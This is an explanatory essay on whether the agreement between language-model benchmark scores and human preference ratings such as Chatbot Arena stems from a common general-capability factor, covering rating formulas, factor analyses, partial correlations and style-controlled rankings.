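# Do Benchmark Scores and Human Preference Ratings of Language Models Agree Because Both Reflect General Capability?

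## How benchmarks and preference votes score a model, and what a common cause would mean

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. People who build, buy or regulate these models compare them mainly by two kinds of score. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model answers correctly, or a similar automatic mark. A preference rating is calculated from many judgements by people who compared two answers and picked the better one. Models that do well on one kind of score usually do well on the other, even though the two procedures have little in common.

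Benchmark scores and human preferences can agree closely. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.86 between models' scores on exam questions and ratings from annotators who chose between pairs of anonymised answers. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise in perfect step, 0 means that they have no linear relation, and −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises.) In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) tested four chat models from Meta's Llama 2 family on 160 benchmarks and collected judgements from more than 2,000 annotators. Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with the human scores. But four models is a very small sample, and these four differ mainly in size, so almost any two measures that improve with size would correlate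 strongly across them.

More capable models do better at nearly everything, including exams and conversations. Benchmark scores could therefore correlate highly with preference ratings even if the benchmark measured nothing that people value in an assistant beyond competence. Statisticians call a factor that moves two measures together a common cause, or confounder.

### Marking answers against a key

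The simplest benchmarks are multiple-choice exams. MMLU, which is widely used, covers dozens of school and university subjects, and a model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. Scripts score mathematics problems by comparing the model's final number with the correct one, and programming tasks by running the model's code and checking the output. Anyone can repeat these tests at little expense, and the results do not depend on anybody's taste.

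Benchmarks also have well-known weaknesses. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, point out that fixed questions can leak into training data and that many requests, such as softening a note telling a neighbour to stop parking in one's space, have no single correct answer. Even where an answer key exists, a score is only evidence about an ability, because leaked questions or errors in the key can change a model's mathematics score without changing its mathematical ability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, borrows a term from psychology and says that a test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure.

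Chiang and colleagues classify evaluations by whether the questions are fixed or regularly refreshed, and by whether the answers are marked against a known truth or by preference. All four combinations exist. For instance, weekly programming contests supply fresh questions with right answers, while AlpacaEval uses a fixed list of open-ended requests and marks the answers by approximating human preference. When a benchmark and a preference rating disagree, the cause may therefore be that people value something other than correctness, or merely that the two use different questions.

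### Votes between two anonymous answers

The best-known source of preference ratings is Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and has been called Arena since January 2026. A visitor types any request and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor may continue the conversation before voting that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after seeing the names do not count towards the official rankings.

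Chiang and colleagues explain that the designers asked for comparisons because it is hard to get a large crowd of strangers to apply one marking scheme. The designers also used keywords to filter out conversations that mentioned a model's or a company's name. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Arena now reports more than 5 million monthly users.

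To turn votes into ratings, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Every model gets one number, R, and the chance that model A wins a vote against model B depends only on the gap between their numbers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A 100-point lead gives the higher-rated model a chance of about 64%, a figure also noted in *The Token Games* (2026), which rates models by puzzle duels. A 400-point lead gives it odds of 10 to 1, or about 91%. The number 400 is a convention from chess. Statisticians often write the same formula with base e instead of 10, and one unit on that scale equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points (*ArtifactArena*, 2026).

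Voters can disagree a lot about two models whose ratings look far apart. In December 2023 the site listed GPT-4-Turbo at 1217 and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo at 1112, which implies that the newer model would win about 65% of votes. Margins are smaller near the top. Gemini 2.5 Pro is first with 1124 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash is tenth with 1061 in a sample ranking that accompanies *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source rating software. By the formula, the first would beat the tenth in only 59% of votes.

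The software chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 64 of 100. Each gap should then be about 100 points, which puts A 200 points above C and predicts that A wins 76% of their meetings. If A wins only 55%, no set of ratings fits all three results, and the software uses the ratings that fit best overall. Summarizing people's preferences with one number per model therefore assumes that those preferences follow a consistent ranking. The ratings can't represent a model that beats most rivals but loses to one particular weaker one.

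At first the site used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. It later switched to a calculation that uses all the votes at once, regardless of order. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) update explains that this makes more sense for models because, unlike chess players, they usually don't improve or decline after release. The new calculation counts a tie as half a win and half a loss.

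The formula uses only the gaps between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would change none of its predictions. A preference rating therefore shows how a model compares with its rivals, but not whether people found its answers good enough. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million Arena votes between model versions that never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, apparently because people had come to expect more. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This supports using the ratings to rank models, but not to measure how satisfied people are with them.

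### Language models and reward models as stand-ins for people

Collecting votes on this scale is expensive and takes time for each new model, so researchers often replace the voters with an LLM judge or a reward model. An LLM judge is a language model that follows written instructions to score or compare answers to a question. A reward model is trained on a collection of preference judgements to score any answer. Training usually converts the difference between two answers' scores into a probability of preference, using the same curve as the Bradley–Terry formula, and adjusts the model so that the answer people preferred scores higher. Developers originally built reward models to train chatbots, which requires feedback on far more answers than people could read.

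Neither LLM judges nor reward models are neutral substitutes for human voters. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that LLM judges can favour an answer because of its position or its resemblance to their own writing. A judge that does well on individual answers can still rank whole models in the wrong order. Reward models inherit whatever is in their training data. UltraFeedback, a data set behind some reward models for honesty, contains over a million preferences from GPT-4, so a benchmark that agrees with such a reward model agrees with an approximation of GPT-4's preferences, which people may or may not share.

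### A common cause in a table of six models

This table illustrates the worry with an invented example. Its second column gives each model's general capability on a scale from 0 to 100, a quantity that nobody can observe in real life.

| Model | General capability (hidden) | Benchmark score | Preference rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 84% | 1290 |
| B | 80 | 88% | 1240 |
| C | 70 | 71% | 1150 |
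| D | 60 | 66% | 1175 |
| E | 50 | 52% | 1060 |
| F | 40 | 47% | 1085 |

Percentages and rating points are different units, so researchers often compare the order of the models instead. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the two orders agree. To calculate it, researchers rank the models from 1 to 6 on each score, take the difference d between each model's two ranks, and compute 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models. Here every model's rank differs by exactly one place, so Σd² is 6 and the rank correlation is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83, which is a strong correlation.

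Yet only capability connects the last two columns. The benchmark swaps A and B from their true order, perhaps because B's developer had trained it on similar questions. Voters put D above C and F above E, perhaps because they liked the tone. These errors are unrelated, so the 0.83 comes entirely from both scores following capability fairly well, the benchmark with a rank correlation of 0.94 and the rating with one of 0.89.

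In practice, researchers don't have the hidden column and must estimate it. They collect scores on many benchmarks and look for a factor, an unobserved quantity that would account for most of the correlations among them. A score's loading is how strongly it rises with the factor. When there is only one factor, the loading is the correlation between the two. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on 10 well-known benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, meaning the differences between models across all the benchmarks, and every loading was above 0.76. With one factor, the share of variance is the average of the squared loadings, so a typical loading was about 0.87.

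A factor of that size is strong evidence that the benchmarks overlap, but much weaker evidence of what they share. The calculation uses only correlations, so researchers have to interpret the factor afterwards. They usually call it "general capability", but Kearns found that in one large collection of results the dominant factor looked more like a proxy for model size.

### What remains once capability is held constant

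The hypothesis that a common cause explains the agreement fits on one line:

benchmark score ← general capability → preference rating

Each arrow stands for an influence, and no arrow runs from the benchmark score to the rating. If that is right, raising a model's score without raising its capability, for example by training it on leaked questions, should not make people like it any better. Gutierrez and colleagues, whose BenchAlign method reweights benchmark questions to match preferences, suggest a "potential overlap" between what models can do and how people perceive them.

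The diagram also predicts how large the correlation should be. Put all three quantities on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that the benchmark has a loading of 0.9 on capability and the preference rating one of 0.8. Then

benchmark score = 0.9 × capability + something unrelated

preference rating = 0.8 × capability + something else unrelated

On this scale, the correlation between two quantities is the average of their product. The terms containing the unrelated parts average to zero, and the average of capability squared is 1, which leaves 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If capability is the only link, the correlation should therefore be 0.72.

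Suppose the observed correlation is 0.73. The partial correlation estimates how much of a relation between two measures is left after holding a third constant. Write r_BP for the correlation between benchmark and preference, r_BC for that between benchmark and capability, and r_PC for that between preference and capability:

partial correlation = (r_BP − r_BC × r_PC) / √((1 − r_BC²)(1 − r_PC²))

The numerator is 0.73 − 0.72 = 0.01, and the denominator is √(0.19 × 0.36), or about 0.26. The partial correlation is therefore about 0.04, so among models of equal capability, a higher benchmark score would barely help predict which one people prefer. If the observed correlation were 0.85, the same loadings would give a partial correlation of 0.50, and benchmark scores and preferences would share something substantial besides capability. If it were 0.60, the partial correlation would be −0.46, and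 among equally capable models, higher scorers would tend to be less popular. For the six invented models, the formula gives −0.04, which is near zero as expected because the table has no second link.

When the loadings are high, small errors in them change the partial correlation a lot, because the denominator is small. If the benchmark's true loading were 0.85 instead of 0.9, the partial correlation in the first example would be 0.16 instead of 0.04. A noisy estimate of capability causes a larger error. Suppose capability is the only link between the two scores, so that they correlate at 0.72, but the researcher's estimate of capability correlates at only 0.9 with actual capability. The loadings on the estimate fall to 0.81 and 0.72, so the formula subtracts 0.58 instead of 0.72 and gives a partial correlation of about 0.34, although the true value is zero. A moderate leftover correlation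 is therefore poor evidence of a second link unless the measure of capability is very good.

### Whether capability is a contaminant depends on the claim

Even if capability accounts for all of the agreement between a benchmark and people's votes, the benchmark is not necessarily flawed.

Someone choosing an assistant may want to know which model people will be happiest with. People are happier with code that runs and sums that are correct, so competence is a large part of what they prefer. Chiang and colleagues had this broad sense of preference in mind when they presented human satisfaction as "the ultimate end-to-end metric". In this sense, capability is part of what the votes measure, and subtracting it would be like rating restaurants after adjusting for the quality of the cooking. The benchmark predicts preference because it measures one of the main reasons for it, so calling the relationship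 "confounded" is misleading.

Capability is a contaminant, however, when a developer defends a benchmark of honesty by showing that it correlates at 0.72 with people's ratings of how honest each model is. A more capable model knows more, so it makes fewer false statements both on the benchmark and in conversation, whether or not it is any less inclined to mislead. Both scores rise, and the developer has validated a second test of knowledge labelled as a test of honesty. The same problem affects any score presented as a measure of helpfulness or good character apart from competence. Capability can also lower such scores. Schaeffer and colleagues found that human scores for safety, and for honesty under adversarial questioning, tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. They suggest that more capable models may break these particular rules more easily, but they acknowledge that the safety benchmarks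 may be poor, and with only four models it is hard to say more.

So a correlation of 0.72 may be good news for the buyer and bad news for the developer of the honesty test. In both cases it matters whether capability is the common cause, and researchers disagree about that. Some hold that one general ability drives both scores, and that little of interest remains after controlling for it. Others hold that preference has causes of its own, such as an answer's length, layout and tone, which is why Arena offers "style control", a version of its ratings that adjusts for some of them. A more sceptical view attributes the common factor to the choice of models compared. Nearly every score will rise together when the models range from very small to very large, but the pattern may be quite different among models of similar ability.

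## The view that one general capability lies behind both scores

The simplest explanation for the agreement is that some models are better than others at almost everything. Benchmarks on unrelated subjects rank models in much the same order, as we would expect if all the scores depended on one underlying ability. People's ratings also rise with that ability, presumably because more capable models make fewer mistakes.

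### Finding a common factor in a table of scores

Researchers can arrange benchmark scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They usually begin by rescaling every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and calculating the correlation between each pair of columns. Ten benchmarks give 45 correlations and 39 give 741, so researchers need a way to summarize them.

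One way to get it is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give more variance.) This sum is the first component. If all k benchmarks correlate with one another at the same positive value r, the best weights are equal, and the first component's share of the total variance is

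share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

Ten benchmarks that correlate at 0.7 give a share of 73%. Ten unrelated benchmarks would give only 10%.

That last figure holds only for an unlimited number of models. In a small table, even random numbers correlate somewhat by chance, which makes the first component look larger than it should. Researchers guard against this with parallel analysis, in which they generate random tables of the same shape, analyse them in the same way, and keep only the components that are larger than the random ones.

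Factor analysis with a single factor assumes that each score is the factor multiplied by a loading, plus an unrelated part specific to that benchmark or rating. The correlation between any two scores, including a benchmark score and a preference rating, should then equal the product of their loadings. Researchers choose the loadings that best reproduce all the observed correlations. If large discrepancies remain, one factor is not enough to explain the correlations.

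### Benchmarks in different subjects rank models alike

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines 39 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that this index predicts a model's scores on the individual benchmarks very well. It also reports that the first component in a principal component analysis of the underlying data, which covered benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, accounted for about half the variance. By the formula above, with a few dozen benchmarks, this implies a typical correlation of just under 0.5.

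The weights in the first component were all positive and fairly even. Among the twelve benchmarks that carry most of the weight, they ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Whenever every pair of benchmarks correlates positively, the weights in the first component must all have the same sign, so finding positive weights adds little to the fact that models good at one thing tend to be good at the others.

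No model has a score on every test, and Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from the five nearest neighbours in the data. Such estimates follow patterns already in the data, so they may make the first component look somewhat larger than it is.

The second component was much smaller, and in a parallel analysis it fell on the borderline of what random data would produce. It gave high weights to tasks in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI concluded that "general capability plus noise" approximates benchmark scores well but does not fully explain them.

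In a simpler analysis without components, Epoch AI also compared benchmarks pair by pair and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. A mathematics benchmark therefore predicts how models will rank at coding almost as well as how they will rank on other mathematics problems. That would be surprising if each benchmark mainly measured skill in its own subject.

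*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models and found an even stronger common factor, which explained 75% of the variance. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers. Parallel analysis supported only one factor. The square of each benchmark's loading is the share of its variance that the factor explains.

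| Benchmark | What models have to do | Loading | Variance due to the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 0.94 | 89% |
| LiveCodeBench | Solve programming problems | 0.93 | 86% |
| SciCode | Write code for scientific research | 0.92 | 85% |
| AA-LCR | Reason over long documents | 0.88 | 77% |
| AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics | 0.87 | 76% |
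| IFBench | Follow precise instructions | 0.86 | 74% |
| Terminal-Bench | Complete tasks on a command line | 0.83 | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer questions in many academic subjects | 0.83 | 68% |
| τ-bench | Carry out tasks in conversation with a user | 0.82 | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard expert questions | 0.77 | 59% |

Tests of following instructions and helping a user in conversation load on the factor almost as heavily as competition mathematics does, though they are much closer to an assistant's daily work. This supports the view that one capability lies behind both scores more than similar loadings on another pair of science exams would, because it suggests that the factor extends to the kind of work people judge when they vote.

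The general factor doesn't extend to every test. The same study gave ten models three tests adapted from human neuropsychology. Their combined score correlated at 0.86 with an average of eleven standard benchmarks, but one version of one test, in which models complete a pattern of shapes in a picture, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Ten models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely. Still, the low correlation illustrates that a factor from ten popular benchmarks describes what those ten have in common, and the people who choose benchmarks tend to choose similar tests.

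### Earlier studies found a general factor and something besides

The method comes from research on human intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. A single general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences in their scores. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2023.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. Although the average correlation between tasks was 0.56, they found three factors rather than one general ability. They interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning and "core language modeling", the skill of predicting the next word in a text. Together the three accounted for 82% of the variance. Reasoning correlated at 0.51 with comprehension but at only 0.22 with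 language modelling.

The finding hardest to reconcile with a single factor is that instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50). Instruction tuning is extra training that teaches a text predictor to follow requests. If one ability lay behind all the tasks, this training should not go with better scores on some and worse scores on others.

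With only 29 models, the three-factor solution fitted the data rather poorly, as the researchers acknowledged. Only eight of the models were instruction-tuned, whereas nearly all the models that people vote on in Chatbot Arena are chat models. The benchmarks that developers now report also rarely include next-word prediction. So the exception may matter little for the agreement between today's benchmarks and preference ratings, but it does show that the number of factors depends on which models and tasks are included.

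Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a far larger sample. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, which left 591. The correlations among their 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

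Even so, a single factor did not fit the data well. It scored 0.81 on a standard fit index, below the researchers' target of at least 0.95. The fit became acceptable when they added a second factor for knowledge and reading, and separate links between three pairs of very similar tests. The general factor was still much larger, with an average loading of 0.81 against 0.50 for the second factor.

Ilić and Gignac offer some mundane reasons why the general factor might be stronger in models than in people. Models do not get tired, so they can take very long tests, which give more reliable scores. The tests were also fairly similar. Nine of the twelve came from MMLU, and some combinations of MMLU subjects correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. Tests this similar will produce a large first factor whether or not a general capability lies behind the scores.

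These studies make it hard to dispute that one dimension explains much of the variation in benchmark scores. In the recent analyses, it accounts for between half and three quarters of the differences. However, in most of the data sets that researchers have examined closely, it is not the only dimension.

### Human ratings of four Llama models

The second half of the argument requires evidence from human judgements. The study by Schaeffer and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to compare individual benchmarks with those judgements, and its main result is what we would expect if one general capability lay behind both scores.

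The four chat models had 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Meta had trained each on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Paid annotators compared the models' answers with those of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on 11,291 single requests and 2,081 longer conversations. The requests ranged from factual questions and recipes to writing, coding and advice. At least three annotators judged each comparison, marking their preference on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged these marks to score each model in 55 categories and subcategories, then compared those scores with the model's scores on 160 benchmarks.

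Most of the 8,800 correlations were strongly positive. Parts of MMLU on nutrition, human ageing and sociology were among the best predictors of human scores, as were several reading tests and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. A model that knows more about nutrition plausibly also knows more about most other things, which would explain these results better than annotators caring specifically about their assistant's knowledge of nutrition.

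Two groups of human ratings did not follow the pattern. Ratings for safety and for behaviour under adversarial questioning fell as most benchmark scores rose. Ratings for help with language and for open-ended question answering had little relation to most benchmarks. This surprised the researchers, since some of the benchmarks consist of open-ended questions.

The negative correlations are consistent with a common cause, because the same cause can raise one score and lower another, just as hot weather raises sales of ice cream and lowers sales of soup. If greater capability made a model easier to talk into harmful answers, capability would explain the negative correlation between benchmark scores and safety ratings. But the negative correlations rule out the simplest version of the view, in which a more capable model is better in every respect that people judge.

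The larger problem is still that the four models differ mainly in size. Any measure that improves at every step from 7 to 70 billion parameters has a rank correlation of exactly 1 with any other measure that does so. The ordinary correlation takes account of the sizes of the steps, but it stays high even when they differ considerably. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 3, 10 correlate at 0.89. By this standard, the size of each model's file on disk would also predict human preference very well.

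With only four models, chance can also produce high correlations. If two measures are unrelated and normally distributed, their correlation across four models is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so one unrelated pair in ten would correlate above 0.8. Chance can't explain why most of the 8,800 correlations were positive. The steady increase in model size can, but the experiment can't separate size from anything else that grew with it.

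Schaeffer and colleagues also applied singular value decomposition, a relative of principal component analysis, to the correlations and found exactly three dimensions. They describe the first as a dominant "general ability" factor and connect the others with safety and with tasks that depend on context or specialised knowledge. However, random scores would also have given three dimensions, because the study compared only four models. A correlation depends only on how far each model's score lies above or below the average, and these four differences always add up to zero, so any three of them determine the fourth. The table of correlations therefore can't have more than three dimensions.

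The relative size of the dimensions is more informative, because the arithmetic doesn't require the first to be much larger than the rest. But the first dimension here is roughly what changes as Llama 2 models get bigger, and the data don't establish that this is general ability.

The same problem affects the study's predictions. The researchers fitted a formula to three of the models, with about 150 benchmark scores as inputs, and used it to predict the human scores of the fourth. The predictions came close. But the 34-billion-parameter model's score probably lies between those of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, and almost any smooth formula fitted without it would put it there. The researchers warned against reading too much into predictions from such a small sample.

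### Capability and Arena rank across 69 models

A better test would compare an estimate of general capability with votes from the public across many models from different developers. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, made this comparison while studying how fast AI is getting cheaper after adjusting for improvements in quality.

To measure quality, Zhu estimated one capability number, θ, for each of 782 models from 4,605 published scores on 64 benchmarks. The formula resembles those that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers:

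ln(s / (1 − s)) = a × (θ − d) + error

Here, s is the share of a benchmark's marks that the model earns, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. For GPQA Diamond, Zhu fixed a at 1 and d at 0. A model with θ = 0 should therefore score 50% on it, one with θ = 1 should score 73%, and one with θ = 2 should score 88%. Because each benchmark has its own difficulty, the method can compare models that took different tests.

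Across the 69 models that also had an Arena ranking, θ and Arena rank had a Spearman correlation of −0.70. The sign is negative because the most popular model has rank one, so more capable models tended to do better with voters. The estimate is reasonably precise, with a conventional 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.81 for its absolute value. It is also much stronger evidence than four Llama models can provide, because the sample isn't limited to one family at four sizes.

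Zhu gives this correlation little weight. It was part of a check on whether θ measures capability at all, alongside correlations of 0.88 with release date and 0.93 with Epoch AI's index, and Zhu remarks that "almost any competent capability measure would pass these checks". Newer models are generally more capable and better liked, so release date alone might well pass them too.

Another of Zhu's results shows that the choice of benchmarks matters little here. Zhu used ten benchmarks to link older and newer models on the same scale. Six of them gave suspicious results, possibly because their questions had leaked into training data. When Zhu removed those six and estimated θ again, the new ranking of models correlated with the old one at 0.998. Because the two versions of θ rank models almost identically, they must also agree with Arena almost equally well. A developer who reports that a new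 benchmark correlates with Arena at 0.7 has therefore shown that it agrees with Arena about as well as a general measure of capability does. To show more, the developer would need a higher correlation, or agreement with Arena that capability can't explain.

If general capability correlates at 0.70 with Arena rank (ignoring the sign) and is the only link between Arena and benchmarks, a benchmark's correlation with Arena should equal its loading on general capability times 0.70. For GPQA Diamond, which has a loading of 0.94, that gives about 0.66. For Humanity's Last Exam, it gives about 0.54. These figures are rough because the loadings come from a different set of models, but they suggest that a graduate science exam should agree fairly well with Arena votes, even though it wasn't designed with chatbot users in mind.

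A correlation of 0.70 also means that capability and Arena rank share only about half of their variation (0.70² = 0.49). Some of the other half is noise in the votes and in θ. The rest could include anything else that makes people prefer one model to another, and the single-capability view requires these other influences to be small or unrelated to benchmark scores.

Zhu could not determine from the data whether capability is one dimension or several, because too few models had scores on the same tests. Some results hinted at several. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, agreed less well with older tests of knowledge than scores on other benchmarks did. Zhu also used answers to individual questions from five benchmarks to estimate ability on each benchmark separately. These estimates had a median rank correlation of 0.73 with θ, but the correlation for chess puzzles was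 only 0.10.

### Votes on Estonian answers

Most of this evidence comes from English. Estonian offers a useful comparison because it has around a million native speakers and models differ widely in how well they write it. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* compared twelve chat models on 57 open-ended questions, 47 translated from an existing English set and ten written about Estonia.

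The correlation between votes and benchmarks varied widely, from 0.86 for national school exams and 0.80 for a test in which models supply the word that matches a definition to 0.48 for correcting grammar and 0.44 for summarising news. All seven tests correlated positively with the votes, and no two tests correlated negatively with each other, as the general-capability view predicts.

If one general capability lies behind both scores, tests that depend heavily on it should also agree with other tests and with the votes, while tests that depend on it less should agree with neither. News summarization fits this prediction well, since it had the weakest relation to both the other tests and the votes. This is probably because the test scored summaries by how much of their wording matched a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words. Grammar correction fits less well. It belonged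 to a group of closely correlated tests that included exams, but it predicted the votes poorly.

That exception is weak evidence because it is based on only twelve models. The 95% confidence intervals overlap considerably, running from about 0.56 to 0.96 around the figure of 0.86 and from about −0.18 to 0.81 around 0.44. Individual models also departed from the trend. Google's Gemma 2 27B answered 76% of the exam questions correctly, compared with 90% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but it scored higher in the votes (0.64 against 0.55).

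The agreement also seems to depend on the language a test was written in. The Estonian study cites research by Wu and colleagues in which benchmarks written for a particular language and culture correlated at 0.68 with human judgements, while translated benchmarks correlated at 0.47 to 0.49. If capability were completely general, translated benchmarks should match human judgements about as well as local ones, apart from errors in the translation. The gap suggests that people are partly judging capability in their own language.

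### A strong association whose cause is open

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others and are rated highly by human judges. This pattern holds across dozens of benchmarks, hundreds of models and at least two languages.

But the correlations do not establish that people prefer a model because it is capable. A developer with a large budget can afford a bigger model and better data, which make the model more capable and raise its exam scores. It can also afford to hire thousands of people to rate draft answers, and then train the model towards the tone and layout they like. Money would then raise both exam scores and votes, so the two would correlate across developers even if voters never noticed whether an answer was correct.

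A similar doubt applies to the factor itself, which may largely be a proxy for model size. Kearns points out that researchers borrowed factor analysis from the study of people, who have no equivalent of model size that predicts their test scores. Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which together with measurement error produce the scores. After allowing for complexity, Kearns found that this model fitted a large collection of results better than ordinary factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared.

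General capability is still real, since larger models do know more and reason better. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" explanation, in which one ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, from a "contingent" one, in which developers work on many separate abilities at once. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same under either explanation. The difference matters for preference ratings because, if the abilities are separate, a developer could improve a model's mathematics without improving its conversation, or the reverse.

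## The view that preference has causes of its own

General capability accounted for only about half of the variation in Arena rank among Zhu's 69 models. The rival view is that much of the rest comes from qualities people like in an answer regardless of the model's competence, such as length, neat layout, confidence and cheerfulness. Developers can give a model these qualities without making it more accurate or better at mathematics, as researchers have done in several experiments.

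### Adjusting votes for length and formatting

In August 2024, Chatbot Arena's organisers tried to explain why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked very high, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds answer length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula.

For each vote, the software counts the tokens, headers, bold passages and lists in both answers. It turns each count into a comparison:

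z = (count in A − count in B) / (count in A + count in B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give z = 0.02, whereas answers of 40 and 20 tokens give z = 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. The software then rescales each z so that the four features are comparable, and adds them to the formula:

ln(odds that A beats B) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

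Each β is a model's rating on the natural scale. Each γ measures how much a lead in one feature raises the odds of winning, and it is the same for all models. The software fits the βs and γs together, so the βs estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

LMSYS published these coefficients:

| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
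|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest effect of the four features. If each feature was rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer that leads by one standard deviation in length wins 56% of votes against an answer from an equally rated model. That lead is worth about 43 rating points, compared with 5 for the same lead in lists. The formatting coefficients are much larger when the formula omits length, because long answers also tend to contain more lists and headers.

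The adjustment moved some models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus gained two places from the adjustment for length and eight from the adjustment for formatting. Formatting therefore affected the ranking more than its small coefficients suggest. A model's movement also depends on how much its formatting differs from its rivals'. Across the 20 models that LMSYS listed, the original and fully adjusted rankings have a rank correlation of about 0.76. The correlation would probably be higher across the whole leaderboard, because no adjustment for formatting would move a very weak model to the top.

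Style control began as an option but had become the default by August 2025, when Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced an exception for the new search leaderboard because style affects votes differently there. A benchmark's correlation with Arena ratings can therefore depend on which version of the ratings a researcher used.

LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis can't completely separate style from quality. Explaining each step of a calculation makes an answer longer and better, so some of the length coefficient may reflect voters' preference for good explanations. In that case, style control penalises models for being helpful. LMSYS proposed randomised trials to resolve this.

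The four features also leave out tone. Arena later used a language model to label the tone of each model's responses in a conversation, and added these labels and emoji counts to the formula. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes and negative ones in 78%. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. After the adjustment, xAI's Grok-3 fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Here too, positive answers may win more often because they also tend to be better.

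### Confidence can hide mistakes

Length and tone would matter less if people reliably noticed errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether they do. One group of crowd workers looked for ten kinds of error in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. A different group rated the quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

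The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material lowered it much less. People may still care about facts but miss the errors. Anyone can spot a refusal, but finding a factual error takes work, and the crowd workers agreed with one another less about factual errors than about refusals.

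In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious, then checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves. Crowd workers missed more factual errors than usual in the authoritative answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowd workers reported more.

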